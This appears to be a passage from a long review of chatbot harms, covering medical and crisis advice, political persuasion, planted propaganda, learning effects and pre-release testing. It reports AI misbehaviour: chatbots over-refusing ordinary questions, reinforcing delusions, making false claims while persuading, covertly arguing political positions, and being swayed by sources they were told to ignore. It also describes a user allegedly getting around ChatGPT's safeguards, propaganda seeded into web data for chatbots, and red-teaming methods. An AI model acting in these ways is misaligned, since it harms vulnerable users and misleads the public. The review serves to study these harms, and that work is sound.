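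Even more was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39% correct. The advice also varied with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

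Users may not notice a poor answer. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated some chatbots' medical answers clearly higher than others', while ten laypeople rated them all favourably. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that user satisfaction is a weak test of medical safety.

Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were acting out a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The trial also tested models from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not the main problem in this trial.

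### Chatbots that ask questions first

One remedy is for the chatbot to interview the user before giving advice. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and their lists of five possible diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot used doctors' standard questions or chose its own.

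Among users who had a diagnosis from a health professional, the chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors because they could not ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbots' lists, but not what users understood or did next, which is where Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most accuracy.

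Two other Google studies leave the same gap. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 adults used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. A chatbot that followed a structured series of steps helped more than a plain one built on the same model. Doctors' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every chat and never had to stop one, but with only 100 patients, this is still compatible with up to about 3% of chats needing to be stopped.

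None of the three Google studies had a group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether people now make better decisions with one. Tests of recent models still find the old weakness. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on patients' messages. The models often recommended non-urgent care to patients who needed urgent care. When important information was missing, they often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for that information.

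OpenAI launched a health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published the following month, tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

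According to the Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use, because people can ask follow-up questions and give more context. Breda and colleagues' results support the idea that a longer exchange can help. But participants in Bean and colleagues' study could send as many messages as they liked, and many still left out important information.

### How many users are in crisis

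In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The table applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that Çelebi (2025) reports in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
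| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It called the analysis initial and warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved.

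The estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many users would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation. The 0.15% figure also leaves out people who only hint at their intentions or never mention them.

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated test rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate among the 1.2 million. Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on what counted as a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

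### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that an earlier version of ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide, as eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and it discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

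OpenAI denied in a court filing that November that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

These are the opposing parties' claims, not a court's findings, and some of them could be true together. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and software can detect a crisis without triggering any action. If the allegation about the flagged messages is true, better detection alone would not have been enough.

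### From detection to human help

To protect someone in crisis, the system has to detect the risk, reply with care, withhold dangerous details and direct the person to human help. In the most serious cases, it may also have to alert someone else.

Detection should cover the whole conversation. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she has lost her job, and on Thursday asks who would look after her dog if she weren't around. Neither message is alarming on its own. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* found that GPT-4 and Claude identified the main risk in every written case, but their severity ratings agreed least with people's in cases of suicide or self-harm, where disclosures can be ambiguous or indirect.

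A chatbot that detects a risk can switch to a more careful model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had begun to do this for some conversations with signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A caring reply acknowledges the person's pain, asks directly whether they are thinking about suicide and whether they are safe now, and doesn't agree that their situation is hopeless. The chatbot should refuse to give information about suicide methods, even if the user says it is for a story or spreads the request over several messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

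Directing someone to help doesn't work if the contact details are wrong. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American number instead of 988, the current crisis line. In Bean and colleagues' trial, a chatbot gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Developers can avoid this by having the system insert a checked number for the user's country instead of using one the model generates.

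Axios also reports that OpenAI planned to let users name a trusted contact. This respects users' wishes better than having the company choose a relative to alert, since that relative might be the person the user is afraid of. OpenAI has also introduced alerts for parents who link their account to a teenager's. Human reviewers check signs of serious distress before an alert is sent. But people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to report them, and a false alarm can frighten a family or expose a private conversation.

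### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are hard to avoid because most users are not in crisis. Take one million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. Then:

- People at risk whom it flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- Other people whom it flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
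- Share of alarms that are right: 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = about 12.5%

Only one alarm in eight is right, and the detector still misses 75 people at risk. Higher specificity makes a big difference:

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 59% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% |

A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1.1% of all users, more than seven times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, so OpenAI must have used a more specific system or corrected for false alarms.

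A chatbot's response to signs of a crisis should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Asking someone whether they are safe does little harm, so the chatbot can do this even when most alarms are false. Calling the police to someone's home requires much stronger evidence.

Human reviewers could check the alarms, but the first detector would produce about 9.1 million a week among 800 million users. If each reviewer checked 500 a week, the company would need more than 18,000 people to read distressing conversations all day, and they would face the same risks as content moderators. A second automatic check could reduce the number of alarms, but it would also miss some of the people the first had correctly flagged.

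### Recent audits

Independent researchers have also tested how chatbots reply to people in crisis. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiose ideas, and 79 similar messages without them. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version produced them.

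All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* says that GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. It adds that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, so those who most need the safer version may be least able to pay for it.

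According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), GPT-5 gave less appropriate replies to psychotic messages at nine times the rate for ordinary ones. This ratio doesn't show how many replies were bad, because it also depends on how rarely ordinary messages got such replies. The researchers tested single messages in August 2025, before OpenAI's October update.

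In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots over whole conversations. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. It tried to draw out unsafe replies in conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored each reply for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

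Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude models had played the users and scored the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with users who had signs of mania or psychosis. To test whether a single reply could change the course of a conversation, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unedited version, a small improvement from changing one message. The result supports checking replies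 before users see them and fits the earlier evidence that chatbots tend to continue in the direction of their previous replies.

The automatic scores are imprecise. Their correlation with clinicians' ratings was 0.49, though the clinicians' ratings correlated even less with one another (0.41). The researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards and instructions that the consumer products include. The University of Oxford cautions that the results don't show how often worrying conversations happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail.

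### When caution leaves people without help

A company could lower its score on such a test by having the chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide. This would be over-refusal, and it could leave someone without help when they ask for it. For a person who has never told anyone, a fixed message with a phone number may feel like another rejection. Refusals would also deny help to a father who wants to know the warning signs to look for in his son, or a woman trying to understand her brother's death.

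In McBain and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini gave direct answers least often, even to low-risk questions about suicide statistics. Medical chatbots can be too cautious as well. In *CARE-Bench*, models often told people to see a professional when self-care would have been enough. This wastes time and money, and users who receive such advice for every minor complaint may ignore it in an emergency.

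A chatbot can usually withhold dangerous details and still keep talking to the user. If someone asks about a method of self-harm, it can say that it won't help with that, ask what has happened, and encourage them to contact a person while continuing the conversation. Developers should test this with pairs of messages, such as one from a person planning to hurt themselves and one from a friend trying to stop them. If the chatbot gives both the same refusal, the friend doesn't get the help they need. The outcome of a refusal is harder to measure, because the company rarely learns whether the user called the helpline or just closed the app.

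### Therapy chatbots

Some chatbots built for therapy have reduced symptoms, which strengthens the case against refusing all emotional conversations. In a 2017 trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 70 students used either Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but there was no such difference in anxiety.

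Woebot mostly used prepared text. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, which used a language model trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, more than in the waiting-list group.

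Some of the difference may come from hope and attention, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, but a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users cannot be supervised as closely. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a supervised, specialised product than for using ChatGPT as a therapist.

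A chatbot that reduces symptoms on average can still fail someone in crisis. Bickmore and colleagues noted in 2018 that if a user typed a statement of suicidal intent when Woebot asked for their negative thoughts, it would reply, "All of these thoughts are great to work on." A trial of 70 students over two weeks could easily miss this failure, so therapy chatbots need crisis tests as well as trials of whether they reduce symptoms.

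## Effects on public opinion and shared knowledge

A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice harms mainly that person, but one that gives millions of people the same slanted account of a tax proposal could affect whether the proposal passes, even if each of them is hardly worse off. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of people in a large international survey used chatbots for news. In Britain, about one in five people use AI to get news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

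### From small effects to social ones

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, 2 million of them use the same chatbot, and the chatbot moves 1% of those users from No to Yes. Those 20,000 switched votes shift the margin by 40,000, or 0.4% of all votes. This would change the result only if the referendum were very close, as some are.

Mistakes also do more damage when many people make the same ones. Imagine 101 people who each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat one chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. People's mistakes were never fully independent, since many read the same newspapers, but a handful of models now answer questions for more than a billion people.

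Outsiders may not notice either problem, because usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, whereas anyone can read a newspaper and criticise its slant. People noticed Grok's claims about "white genocide" because it made them in public. If a chatbot left out some of the arguments without saying so, that would be much harder to notice.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

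In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to its effect, although a common fear is that chatbots will tailor their arguments to each user. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The model's instructions mattered more. When the researchers told it to use plenty of facts and evidence, it shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could.

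The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind the most. With its help, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A company therefore can't prevent this kind of misuse just by guarding its own best models.

The more persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An estimated 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of settings, against an average of 16%. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information was no more convincing. Accuracy may instead fall because a model that has to make a great many claims runs short of true ones.

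### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants discussed a British policy by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI or a person. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and chose the issues.

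| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI outperformed people mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The written format also suited the AI better than canvassers, who are used to talking to people face to face.

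In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

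Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why hidden persuasion did so little

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which the other side was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

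For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
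|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The broader measure of attitude, which combined three questions, showed a small effect.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it openings. Even people who received the argument shifted their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. The hidden version contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. That fits the earlier finding that chatbots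 persuade by making many claims.

Timing probably matters too. People answered questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas many users had seen the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. The effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opportunity to make the argument in the previous 24 hours.

The experiments are consistent with one another. A chatbot can change many minds in a long argument about politics, but few users start one. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. The risk is greater when the persuader can start the conversation, as a political campaign can by sending text messages.

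The size of the effect also depends on the issue. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the open conversation moved people by the equivalent of about 12 points on a 100-point scale. PsyPost reports that in an American trial by Lin and colleagues, a six-minute chat moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points.

A company could also lose customers through hidden persuasion. Compared with the control group, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot found their chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

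### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also use facts to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of AI conversations, in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

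These were also survey experiments, so they don't show how many believers would seek out such a conversation outside a study. The same method can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Errors in answers about the news

Chatbots can mislead people even when no one intends them to. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Journalists checked 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

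Nearly half the answers had a significant problem, though not always a factual error. The most common problem was sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

The assistants had more trouble with fast-changing stories. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

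The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom give. The broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots treat their work. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a newer, narrower test. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

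In an NPR test of foreign propaganda, six chatbots with web access corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). In 18 of 120 searches on search engines (15%), the relevant links on the first page contained only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google objected that such questions are rare. The test's 30 questions covered only 15 false stories, too few to rank the products precisely, but the results show why a chatbot's errors should be compared with those of the tools people would otherwise use.

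Over time, chatbots could also weaken the reporting they rely on. If readers get their answer without visiting the news site, the publisher earns less. The EBU and BBC cite the Financial Times, which reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving through search.

### Propaganda planted for chatbots to find

Propagandists can reach a chatbot's users through its training data or the web pages it looks up to answer questions. The best-known attempt is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

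In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often, in only 5% of answers. Pravda sites were mentioned in 8% of answers, mostly to debunk them. The researchers argue that chatbots use such sites when they can find little reliable coverage of a subject, a gap known as a data void. The two tests used different questions, which may explain much of the difference. Flooding the web could still work for obscure claims that no reputable outlet has checked.

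Fact-checkers can fill some of these gaps. Abu-Fadel reports a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of other false stories. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to recognise as false, so their articles may not account for the whole difference.

Governments that control their own media may influence models without targeting them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Questions about China's leaders, for example, drew more positive answers in Chinese than in English, a difference that testing only in English would miss.

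*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss the subject.

Developers can block known propaganda sites, but this misses propaganda on other sites. *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, found that a blocklist missed 251 pages supporting the propaganda, 69% of them on mainstream news, government, international or fact-checking sites. GPT-5-nano detected 76% of the propaganda pages, but 35% of the pages it flagged were not propaganda. It tended to mistake factual coverage of a subject for support.

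*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed sanctioned Russian sites from its training text and also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses opposing views. This reduces propaganda, but it may also remove independent Russian writing on the same topics.

Telling a model to ignore a bad source is not enough to stop the source from influencing its output. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a Reuters article alongside text from an unknown source that they were told to ignore. The unknown source still influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3's.

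### Fraud and propaganda written with chatbots

Some people use language models to deceive others. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) had AI tools research 101 volunteers online and write each of them a personalised phishing email, the kind that tries to get the reader to click a harmful link. Fifty-four percent clicked, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for ordinary spam was 12%. The study used a harmless link and measured clicks rather than theft, but automation lets a criminal send such emails to far more people than writing them by hand would.

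Propaganda shows a similar pattern. In an experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) with more than 8,000 Americans, about 24% of those who read nothing agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Wack and colleagues (2025) found that after a pro-Russian website started using a language model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found its articles about as persuasive as before.

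### Sameness of writing and opinion

AI help can make people's work more alike, even when it is honest. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike.

Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles, even when they wrote about their own food or festivals. Suggestions can also affect opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who had a writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

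These experiments used single sessions and older models, so they do not show that writing or opinions are converging across a whole country. Writing may also lose much less variety when people ask a chatbot only to correct the grammar in text based on their own ideas than when they ask it what to write.

### Learning and loss of skill

Most research on AI in education can't test cause and effect. A Stanford review from November 2026, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, found only 52 studies that could among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

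An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) shows why it matters how students use a chatbot. Nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version or neither. The tutoring version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped prepare.

| | Practice, compared with no chatbot | Later exam without help |
|---|---|---|
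| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | about the same |

The tutoring version prevented the harm but did not improve exam results, so a company that judged it by the practice sessions would overestimate its benefit. Students can also switch to an ordinary chatbot, so a tutoring mode works best when they want to learn or when a teacher is watching.

Adults learning a skill can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

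There is less evidence that AI makes people lose skills they have than that it keeps them from learning new ones. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to look for growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28% to 22%. The system was not a chatbot, and the patients may have changed over the period, but the result suggests that experts can get out of practice.

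Not every such loss is a harm. An office worker who has a chatbot format letters may get worse at formatting and never need the skill again. The loss matters if the person will have to do the task without the chatbot, needs the skill to check its work, or was doing the task to learn. An accountant can safely have a chatbot add a column of figures if she would still notice a clearly wrong total.

### Accuracy and cited sources

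A chatbot can become more accurate without becoming less useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed. But an accurate chatbot can still manipulate people by misleading them with a one-sided choice of true facts, as in the model of delusional spirals, which covered a single user.

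Developers could also have chatbots refuse more questions about recent news. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, while their rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Returning to the old refusal rate would deny people many correct answers, so when evidence is limited, it is better for a chatbot to say what it found and how reliable that information is.

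Citations help people who check them, but *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The linked page also may not support the answer. NPR cites research that found that the linked pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Companies could automatically check whether a page supports a claim before citing it.

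### Warnings and disclosure

Short warnings can make chatbots less politically persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning roughly halved the change in political opinion without significantly reducing general trust in AI. Telling participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

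Warnings can also make mistaken beliefs harder to correct. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a message calling ChatGPT politically biased made it less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economic policy. A warning is therefore easiest to justify when a chatbot is actually run on behalf of a campaign or an advertiser. Such a chatbot should disclose its sponsor even if this changes few minds, because users have a right to know who they are dealing with.

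Companies can also publish their chatbots' instructions. xAI began doing so after the "white genocide" episode, so outsiders could see the line it added to Grok's prompt in July 2025. But published instructions do not show a slant that comes from training, so people also have to test the chatbots' answers.

### Tests of even-handedness and outside access

A common way to test a chatbot for political bias is to give it the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a healthcare policy, and compare the depth and quality of the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used Claude to grade the replies, so the scores need independent confirmation.

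Equal treatment is a good standard for disputes about values, but a poor one when one side has its facts wrong. A test that uses only direct political questions can also miss a slant. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment brought up basic income in conversations about jobs and money, so testers would need to include everyday subjects like these.

Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and watching for changes. But such audits would miss answers that depend on a user's history or memory settings, and they can't show how many people ask about a subject. Velez and colleagues had to build a chatbot and pay people to use it, and their figures on political conversations with Claude came from Anthropic. Companies could let independent researchers run their own counts on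 stored conversations, with names removed and the data kept on the companies' systems.

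## Testing chatbots for harm before release

Audits of a released chatbot find faults after people have already encountered them, so developers also test models before release. SafetyKit, an early public toolkit for this testing, illustrates how much such tests can miss. In *SAFETYKIT*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) tried the toolkit on five chatbots, including the language model GPT-2 and two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot.

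### What SafetyKit checked

To test whether the chatbots produced offensive text, the researchers sent each one four sets of 180 messages: polite small talk, tweets, abusive messages and attempts to provoke it. They checked the replies with three tools: a list of offensive words, a trained classifier and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. At least one tool flagged 1% of the smaller BlenderBot's replies to small talk and 13% of GPT-2's. For the abusive messages, the figures were 19% and 41%.

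The tools rarely agreed. All three flagged the same reply at most 6% of the time in any set. In the comparison described earlier, Perspective found only 35% of the unsafe messages, and even the classifier missed about half. A reply that no tool flagged could therefore still be abusive.

SafetyKit also tested whether chatbots agree with hateful remarks. It combined 17 social groups, ten insults and three phrasings into 510 statements. Over half the replies from the chatbot DialoGPT began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the insult. One tool for detecting agreement counted the "don't" as disagreement. When three of the authors labelled 75 replies themselves, that tool's labels did not correlate significantly with theirs. The best tool's correlation was 0.61.

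The toolkit had no test for dangerous advice, because the right reply depends on the emergency and on what the user knows. It supported ratings by crowdworkers, but these were optional. Dinan and colleagues warned that top scores were not enough to justify a release. A pass meant only that imperfect tools had found little offensive English in the replies to a few hundred messages.

### Five ways to test a chatbot

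| Method | What the chatbot receives | Who or what scores it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The same prepared messages for every model | An automatic tool or a judge model | Misses faults that nobody wrote a question about |
| Red teaming | Messages from people or models trying to cause harm | The red teamer, other raters or a judge model | Finds faults but not how common they are |
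| Simulated users | Messages from a language model playing a character | Usually a judge model | The character behaves unlike a real user |
| Replayed conversations | Real conversations, cut off after a user's message | Usually a judge model | Tests one new reply, not where it would have led |
| Trials with people | Whatever the participants write | Questionnaires, or what participants decide or do | Too small and short to detect rare harms |

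Fixed questions are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models. But a second message written in advance can't respond to the chatbot's first answer, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises such tests for producing unnatural, shallow conversations. Results also depend on the wording. In SafetyKit, slightly rephrasing the same insult could turn BlenderBot's strong agreement into mild disagreement.

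Red teamers can change their approach until something works, so they find faults that a fixed list of tests would miss. What they find depends on their skill, imagination and time, and the work can distress them.

Of these methods, only trials with people measure what users do with an answer. In the British medical trial described earlier, the models did well on their own, but the people using them did not. Testing the models alone would have missed most of that problem.

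### How realistic simulated users are

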